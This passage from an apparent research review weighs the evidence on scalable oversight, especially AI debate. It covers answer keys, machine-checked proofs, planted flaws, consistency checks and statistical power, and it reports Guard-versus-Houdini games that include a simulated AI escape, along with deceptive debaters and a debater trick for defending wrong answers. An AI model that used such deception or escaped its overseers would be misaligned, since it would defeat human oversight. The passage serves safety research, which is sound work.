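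The method also favours questions that resolve soon. Paleka and colleagues also released questions about events up to 2028, but nobody can score the accuracy of forecasts on them until then. Fluri and colleagues note that a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. If a company holds back a model because reviewers expect it to cause harm, the company may never learn whether they were right.

Other questions have no fixed date by which they will be answered. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Models proposed answers, other models called validators screened them, and people checked those that passed. In the August 2025 results, answers to 144 questions had passed. People were able to check 91 of these and found 10 correct. Many of the wrong answers cited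 references that did not exist, and the validators had not caught this.

To measure how accurate the validators were, Nie and colleagues had to use questions with known answers, which they took from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The most precise validator accepted 16 of 65 right answers and 24 of 435 wrong ones, so 40% of the answers it accepted were right. That percentage depends on the share of all the answers that were right, which was 13% here but is unknown for a set of unsolved questions. If the share had been 2%, a validator with the same error rates would have been right about only 8% of the answers it accepted.

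Unsolved questions are more like superhuman ones than exam questions are, since even the researchers do not know the answers. But an expert still has to be able to recognise a right answer. The 53 questions that people could not check contributed nothing to the result, although they may be the closest to those that need scalable oversight.

### Proofs that a program can check

If the answer is a mathematical proof, a program can check it in place of an expert. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, which would take more than six months to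 read at one line per second without stopping.

The code is in Lean, a proof-checking language. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results in the code. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the day after the announcement. Mathematicians had failed to settle this question for more than 160 years, and they now have a reliable answer that did not depend on anyone reading the whole argument.

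People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about, because the program would also accept a correct proof of a slightly weaker statement. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short and uses terms with exact definitions. Nobody has an exact definition of "this model is safe to release", so a program could check the steps of a safety argument without showing that its conclusion means what people think it means.

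Lean's result is also less informative when it rejects a proof, because the idea may be wrong or the code may just have left out a detail. An experiment that counted every rejected proof as false would sometimes mark a correct judge as mistaken.

### Building the answer into the task

Researchers can also plant a mistake in a correct argument. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five sets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Models made some of the mistakes by themselves, and others were deliberate. For 191 graduate-level science questions, specialists reviewed misleading solutions and rewrote most of them, aiming to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. The answer key records where the first error occurs.

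With this information, researchers can tell whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason. If a debater wins with a spurious objection to a solution that happens to be wrong, the judge's accuracy goes up even though the debate did not reveal the real problem. The programmers who supplied a human baseline read arguments about whether a piece of code worked, and 92.2% of the time they correctly judged whether the argument had reached the right verdict. But when it had not, their account of what was wrong with the argument matched the reference account only 59.6% of the time, and when it had reached the right verdict through bad reasoning, their account matched only 26.4% of the time. Recchia and colleagues think some of these mismatches reflect real ambiguity about what the error was.

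A researcher can plant a flaw that they would not be able to find themselves. For example, a researcher who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, though neither debater could work them out. Planted flaws can therefore test whether debate copes with obfuscated arguments, if the researcher does not tell the debaters where the flaw is. But people can plant only the kinds of mistakes they think of, and Recchia and colleagues warn that a deceptive model, or one trained to win debates, may make different kinds.

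The rules of a game determine who wins. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had one model, the Guard, try to stop another, the Houdini, in four games. They gave each model an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), where H is the Houdini's rating and G is the Guard's, so a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

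They then estimated how skill at each game rises with a model's general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. They used the fitted lines to project how often oversight would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the overseer. The projections allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model vets a somewhat stronger one, which then vets the next.

| Game | What decides the winner | Projected success of oversight |
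|---|---|---|
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | The rules | 13.5% |
| Debate | An answer key | 51.7% |
| Finding hidden behaviour in a program | Automated tests and the Guard's verdict | 10.0% |
| Simulated attempt to escape from an AI company | A model acting as narrator | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate only because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time. The other rates are low, but they are extrapolated from trends in relatively simple games, and no one has observed them.

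Games provide an opponent with a reason to deceive, and researchers can vary how much stronger that opponent is. But some games still need a judge or an answer key. In the escape game, the narrator decided whether the AI had got out, so a mistake by the narrator would have made the result wrong. The rules of Mafia determine who won, but the ability to spot a liar in a party game may have little to do with the ability to find the weak point in a safety assessment.

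### Records of what people cannot judge

Sometimes a question that people judge badly has an answer on record. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had stated their gender, which supplied the answer key. Five people labelled 100 test pairs and were right 60% of the time. A model trained on the true labels scored 80.5%.

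The researchers' own method, internal coherence maximisation, scored 79.7% without any human labels. It starts with eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, looking for a set with a high value of

U = α × P − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. In this task, a contradiction would be labelling post A as more likely than post B to have been written by a man, and also labelling B as more likely than A.

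This is a real gap in ability, since the people had the same text as the model. The answer key also does not depend on expert judgement, unlike the labels in a typical sandwiching study. However, the model may rely on many faint patterns in the writing that it could not put into words. Recchia and colleagues point out that debate could go wrong on questions like this, because training might reward a debater for choosing the most defensible answer rather than the most likely one. The task therefore suits weak-to-strong training better than debate.

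Some tasks also have no record of the right answer. When Wen and colleagues used their method to help train a chat assistant, there was no record of which replies were best. They scored the assistant with a reward model that Anthropic had built for Claude 4 Opus. The assistant scored as well on average as one trained with human labels, but this result is only as reliable as the reward model.

### Why consistent answers can still be false

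Consistency checks need no answer key. Fluri and colleagues check whether a model's answers satisfy relations that the true answers must satisfy. For example, Argentina cannot be more likely to win the World Cup than to get through its group stage. If a model's forecasts break this rule, at least one is wrong, though the check does not show which.

Such checks can expose mistakes by systems that are far better than people. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela, a chess engine that plays well above human level and rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns or castling rights, turning or reflecting the board should not change its rating. Yet in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings for these equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1. A beginner could tell that at least one of the ratings was wrong without knowing the correct one.

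Passing the checks proves much less. Suppose a researcher asks a model 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions, along with the opposite of each. The model can give 2^20 (more than a million) consistent sets of answers, only one of which is entirely correct. More rules would eliminate some of the wrong sets, but a human simulator that imitated a careful person could still pass.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often this happens. They took 800 finance questions with known answers and changed them in up to ten ways, such as rewording them, translating them or shuffling the options. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the versions, giving 23,170 results.

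| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Inconsistent answers | 1,577 | 801 |

Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, so consistency is some evidence that an answer is correct. But 60% of the mistakes were among the consistent answers, and in 77.7% of those cases the model had given the same wrong answer to every version, so asking again would not have revealed the mistake.

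Asking a different model is better, but the benefit is limited because models can share mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a second model's surprise at an answer is a better sign of error than the answering model's own uncertainty. But Zhang and colleagues' two models shared 159 consistent mistakes, whereas independent errors would have produced about 45 shared mistakes of any kind.

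Consistency becomes less useful as a check once someone optimises for it. Paleka and colleagues found that the forecasters with the best results on some checks, such as those involving conditional probabilities, also tended to have the best Brier scores, with a correlation above 0.9. Other checks were barely informative, and the researchers needed the real outcomes to identify the informative ones. They then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks it had used, but not on others, and its forecasts became no more accurate.

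The success of Wen and colleagues' method, which searches for labels that fit together, may seem to conflict with this. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) attributes this success to the search favouring answers that the model already found plausible after its first stage of training. This works when that training has given the model a good grasp of the subject. The method did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tried it on a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, a preference that the model had no way of knowing.

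A check can support a claim if there is a known limit on how often a false claim would pass. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule. Suppose the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one. An organiser who correctly checks one requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the problem. After 300 such checks, the chance of having missed it is about 5%, however persuasively a model has defended the schedule. No one knows a similar limit for a safety assessment. A false assessment might pass every consistency check that reviewers could think of.

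### A possible experiment with new proofs

Researchers could combine planted flaws with machine-checked proofs. They would take claims from AI-written proofs of problems that were open until recently and ask mathematicians from other fields to judge whether each claim is true. The mathematicians would decide before seeing the result of the Lean check.

Intermediate steps would work better than famous theorems. Judges already know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, so they might accept any argument for it. That proof also came without a paper to explain it, so someone would have to write out the reasoning in ordinary mathematical language. For half of the claims, the researchers would change the statement slightly to make it false and have a model write the most convincing proof it could. To be certain that each altered claim is false, they would need to disprove it in Lean, since a rejected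 proof might only be incomplete.

Each judge would give a probability before reading the argument and again afterwards. Some would read the argument alone, some would take part in open consultancy, and others would watch a debate. All the judges would also mark the step they thought was wrong. The researchers could then compare how many false claims each group accepted, how many true ones it rejected, and how often it found the real flaw.

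The experiment would take a lot of the judges' time. Suppose they accept 30% of the false claims after reading alone and 15% after a debate. The researchers would need roughly 120 independent verdicts on false claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With an equal number of verdicts on true claims, three groups and three hours per verdict, the judges would work for more than 2,000 hours.

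In return, the experiment would test judges who can see the whole argument but lack the expertise to assess it easily, on claims that were settled only recently. It would also test obfuscated arguments directly, because the researchers would know where each flaw was and could see whether the honest debater found it. A harder version would first train the dishonest debaters to persuade similar judges.

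Good results might still not carry over to open-ended research. A critic needs to find only one false step to reject a proof, but a safety assessment also depends on the combined evidence from many imperfect experiments.

Models may also be unusually good at criticising proofs, because developers can reward them whenever a program accepts their work. The same concern applies to DeepMind's experiment with competition mathematics. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, AISI asks for tests of work that has no uniquely verifiable solution, such as research advice, and for evidence that scores on those tests do not simply rise with training on checkable tasks. Judges may also be more impartial about an obscure step in a proof than about the safety of their own company's next model.

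## Why mixed results have neither confirmed nor retired debate

Experiments on debate have produced gains, losses and null results, and neither its supporters nor its critics seem to have changed their views much. Part of the reason is that a result should change anyone's view only to the extent that it is more likely if debate would work on superhuman questions than if it would not.

Suppose, for illustration, that a typical experiment has a 70% chance of favouring debate if debate would work on superhuman questions, and a 50% chance if it would not. The second figure is high because a hidden text or a weak baseline can produce a gain either way. Someone who starts at even odds multiplies them by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, for each positive result and by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, for each null result. After two positive results and one null result, the odds are 1.4 × 1.4 × 0.6, or about 1.18 to 1, which is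 a probability of 54%.

The table compares this with a more discriminating test. Debate has an 80% chance of passing that test if it would work on superhuman questions and a 20% chance if it would not.

| Results so far | Probability that debate works, typical test | Probability that debate works, more discriminating test |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | 58% | 80% |
| One null | 38% | 20% |
| Two positives, one null | 54% | 80% |
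| Six positives, four nulls | 49% | 94% |

Six positive results in ten typical experiments would barely change this person's view. One positive result on the better test is slightly stronger evidence than four in a row on the typical one. These figures also assume that the experiments are independent. Many debate studies used the same reading test and may share its flaws, so together they provide weaker evidence than the table suggests.

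Most disputes about a debate result are about how likely that result would be if debate could handle superhuman questions, and how likely it would be if debate could not. Someone who attributes a success to the hidden text is arguing that it would probably have happened even if debate could not handle such questions. Someone who attributes a failure to weak models is arguing that debate could fail now and still work later. Either may be right, but if researchers accept every such argument, the two probabilities become equal and no result is evidence for or against debate.

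### Discounting a success

Debate helped Khan and colleagues' AI judges a lot, but it did not help most of Carro and colleagues' judges as much. Carro and colleagues attributed the difference to the text hidden from Khan's judges. Debate gave those judges facts they lacked, whereas Carro's judges already had a belief that debate had to change. This explanation is reasonable because debate lost most of its advantage over an unaided judge when Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text.

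*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* shows how a weak comparison can make debate look better than it is. The researchers trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about hidden stories, along with a judge that answered 77.7% of new questions correctly. A "blind" judge, given only the question and the two possible answers, scored 67.0%. The difference shows that the arguments contained useful information, but a single adviser or a page of quotations might have been just as useful. The result is therefore weak evidence that debate beats other methods, though the comparison was adequate for the project's purpose, which was to find out whether models of that generation were good enough for debate research at all.

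A judge's own knowledge can also make debate look better than it is. Carro and colleagues attribute their AI judges' high final accuracy to facts that were probably in the models' training data. That is a good reason to discount GPT-5.2's 90% accuracy after a debate, but prior knowledge does not explain the five-point rise, since the model had the same knowledge before the debate.

### Discounting a failure

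The Anthropic researchers had hoped that judges would become more accurate as the debaters improved, but they saw no strong effect. The update expressed doubt that this "should be a significant negative update" and suggested that the limited abilities of current models might be the reason. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found the expected trend with other models, which partly supports this explanation, but their experiment also used a text hidden from the judges.

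Irving gave a similar explanation in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. People can debate for hours, but models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of back-and-forth, so Irving thinks current experiments cannot show how a superintelligent system would debate. This is plausible, but researchers have now blamed weak debaters across several generations of models, and they need to specify what result would count against the explanation. Irving's version could be tested, because researchers can measure how many turns a debate lasts before accuracy falls. If models learn to sustain long debates and judges still don't benefit, weak debaters will no longer explain the lack of benefit.

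Lack of training is a more convincing explanation for a judge's poor results when researchers go on to train the judge. The Anthropic team expected an untrained judge to do worse than one that could read the passage, so they trained theirs. Its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while the blind judge, trained on the same questions, stayed at about 67%. Against an untrained judge, the debater had also learned to defend wrong answers with a stock opening, which conceded that the right answer might look correct "at first glance". The debater stopped doing this when the team trained the judge alongside it.

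Carro and colleagues suggest that some of their failures occurred because debate helps most when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and the small open models too far behind. This explanation can account for almost any failure unless someone says beforehand which judges should benefit, because a judge can be called either too strong or too weak. It also fits the data imperfectly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85%, but GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. The human judges, who were presumably furthest behind the debaters, also improved. Carro and colleagues call the idea tentative because they did not deliberately vary the gap.

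Elasky and colleagues' explanation is that the critic was no better than the judge. This is easier to test, because researchers can compare the two before any debate.

### What one human study can settle

Carro and colleagues' human experiment is among the most encouraging for debate, but as a single study it leaves much uncertain. After a debate, 53 of 92 judges (57.6%) were right, compared with 39 of 80 (48.8%) after consultancy. The paper reports that debate significantly improved on the judges' starting accuracy and that consultancy did not. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not establish that the groups differ.

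The difference in final accuracy is 8.9 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.576 × 0.424/92 + 0.488 × 0.512/80) = 0.076,

or 7.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −6 to +24. The result is compatible with debate being somewhat worse than consultancy and with its being far better.

If the true difference were 8.9 points, a study would need about 490 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With groups of 92 and 80 judges, the chance is about 21%. A null result would therefore be likely even if debate had a real and useful advantage. Carro and colleagues had planned for a medium-sized effect, which would be a difference of roughly 25 points in a simple comparison of two groups near 50%.

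The answer also depends on which comparison a researcher chooses. The next table gives three, all calculated from the published percentages.

| Comparison between debate and consultancy | Debate's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 9 points | −6 to 24 |
| Final accuracy, among judges with the same general belief | 11 points | −3 to 26 |
| Change from each group's starting accuracy | 19 points | 2 to 36 |

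The last row favours debate, though not by a secure margin. It also slightly overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more mistakes to correct. Each comparison is defensible, so a researcher who chose one after seeing the data could report either a success or a null result. Researchers therefore need to choose the comparison before they see the data.

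### The missing pass mark

Even if researchers chose the comparison in advance, they would still need to decide how large a lead is enough. The main research plans for debate do not give a figure, although several describe what success would look like.

The Anthropic team set three conditions to meet before they began training, the more expensive part of their project. The debater had to produce reasonable arguments for both right and wrong answers. Its win rate had to rise steadily as the most convincing argument was chosen from a larger number of them. The judge had to beat a blind judge, even one allowed to reason at length. The conditions did not include a minimum size for the judge's lead or a result that would count against debate itself.

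The same update describes what its author would find "a really convincing demonstration". Researchers would train a debater and a judge on several tasks with known answers, then freeze the judge and train the debater on a new task by having it debate itself. If debate works, the judge should eventually give reliably good answers on the new task, without having been trained on that task's correct answers. A company would have to use debate in much the same way, training the judge on questions people can answer, then using it on questions they cannot. This is the closest these plans come to a criterion for success, but the update does not define "reliably" numerically.

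UK AISI's 2025 research agenda expresses the goal as a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is the share of errors a developer can tolerate. It does not choose a value for ε. A single value might not be enough because, as the agenda warns, an advanced model could control which answers are wrong, and even a few errors on the most important questions could be disastrous. The agenda also lists whether "the debate game actually works" among its open empirical problems.

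Another of the agenda's proposals would produce a score. One team would train a misaligned goal into a model by any means within a limit on computing power. A second team would then apply the alignment method without knowing what the first had done. The researchers would measure how much of the bad behaviour remained, but the agenda sets no threshold for an acceptable amount.

Mixed results haven't settled whether debate works, partly because people want to use it for different purposes. A comment on the Anthropic update describes debate as mainly a method for low-stakes settings, where average performance matters. A judge who is right 80% of the time might provide a useful training signal in those settings, but would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a dangerous model, because one wrong verdict could cause serious harm.

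The required accuracy also depends on whether a developer can discard verdicts. In Carro and colleagues' pooled data on people who had read a debate, 61.3% of verdicts were right. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75.0% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. A developer who needs some trustworthy training examples could use only the confident verdicts, but a reviewer who has to decide about one particular model cannot do that.

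None of these plans includes an experimental result that would lead its authors to give up on debate. A theoretical result might provide clearer grounds for doing so than an experiment. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution hopes to prove, in simplified settings, that some oversight methods work and others fail. Irving also wants the organisation to celebrate obstacles as much as successes, as complexity theorists do with their best-known proofs that certain approaches cannot work. But a proof that debate fails would rule it out in practice only if the simplified setting captured what matters about real models and judges.

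### Who left debate research and who stayed

Without a stopping rule, researchers have had to decide for themselves whether to continue studying debate. The reasons they gave show how much they relied on evidence when deciding.

Debate began at OpenAI in 2018, and the company followed the original paper with experiments on people. *Writeup* names Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving as the main researchers. This project produced the clearest case of evidence changing researchers' direction. After finding obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano concluded that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify. They turned to studying when to trust what a model has generalised from its training data, and thought that machine-learning experiments or theory would suit this better than more experiments on people.

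They did not say that debate had failed. Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, interviewed Barnes that April, while Barnes was still at OpenAI. The two discussed lessons from the human debates and a technique that might supplement debate rather than replace it.

Public interest in debate seemed to fade over the next two years, and some observers suspected that obfuscated arguments were the cause. Researchers closer to the work said instead that language models could do little beyond writing critiques, and that few people wanted to run more toy tasks or human-only experiments.

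In Filan's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, released in July 2022, Irving was asked what had happened to debate and replied, "I'm still doing that stuff". He had moved to DeepMind, where his team had not yet built a system for long debates with many rounds, and most of the major uncertainties remained. The team had been working on components, such as a model that supports its claims with quotations, which would give debaters more checkable facts on which to end an argument. The delay was due to engineering, so it is little evidence of whether debate works.

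Researchers at New York University and Anthropic also took up debate. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman called debate between AI systems, moderated by a person, their main agenda. To address the earlier problem of obfuscated arguments, their version let the judge leave a debate undecided when neither side had made a clear case. The update's author found Anthropic's 2023 results promising enough to continue the work, but the first priority was more tasks and more data, which "would greatly increase my faith in these results". In the October 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who had led the New York University experiments with human debaters, was still describing what the research lacked.

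In May 2025 UK AISI made scalable oversight the "initial focus" of its alignment team (Hilton 2025, *UK AISI Alignment Team*) and began with debate. The team's reasons were mostly theoretical. It considered honesty probably necessary for the safety of superintelligent systems and easier to define than other goals, and it had a new protocol designed to handle obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues used their safety case to identify the remaining gaps. The team conceded in its agenda that theory predicts debate training will not produce approximately honest systems while the problem of obfuscated arguments remains unsolved. It chose debate because it could see which problems to work on, and did not claim that earlier experiments had shown the method to work.

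Someone can also find this research worthwhile without believing in debate, because part of the work could still be useful if results on debate were poor. One commenter on the agenda did not expect debate to succeed but welcomed the smaller problems the team had identified, because solving them would help other approaches too. Someone who replied agreed that it was important for some of the ideas to be useful independently of debate.

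Irving left UK AISI in 2026 for family reasons, so the departure is not evidence about debate. Its Alignment Project, which sets out problems for outside researchers, still includes questions about how debate protocols interact with what an AI system reveals or withholds. Google DeepMind published its debate training experiment in August.

Irving's new organisation shows a change of emphasis. In its launch statement, Irving gives a general reason for founding it, that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and alignment may not be ready. Scalable oversight is one of six initial research areas, alongside learning theory, complexity theory, the study of models' personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody has a good solution to obfuscated arguments, and guessed that the eventual answer would combine scalable oversight with an understanding of personas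 and of how models learn. Much of the evidence that influenced this shift came from outside debate research. Experiments in the last few years have shown that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other ways, and that good behaviour can spread similarly. Irving thinks this pattern might help preserve good behaviour as models become superintelligent, which gives researchers a promising alternative to work on even if they have learned nothing new about debate.
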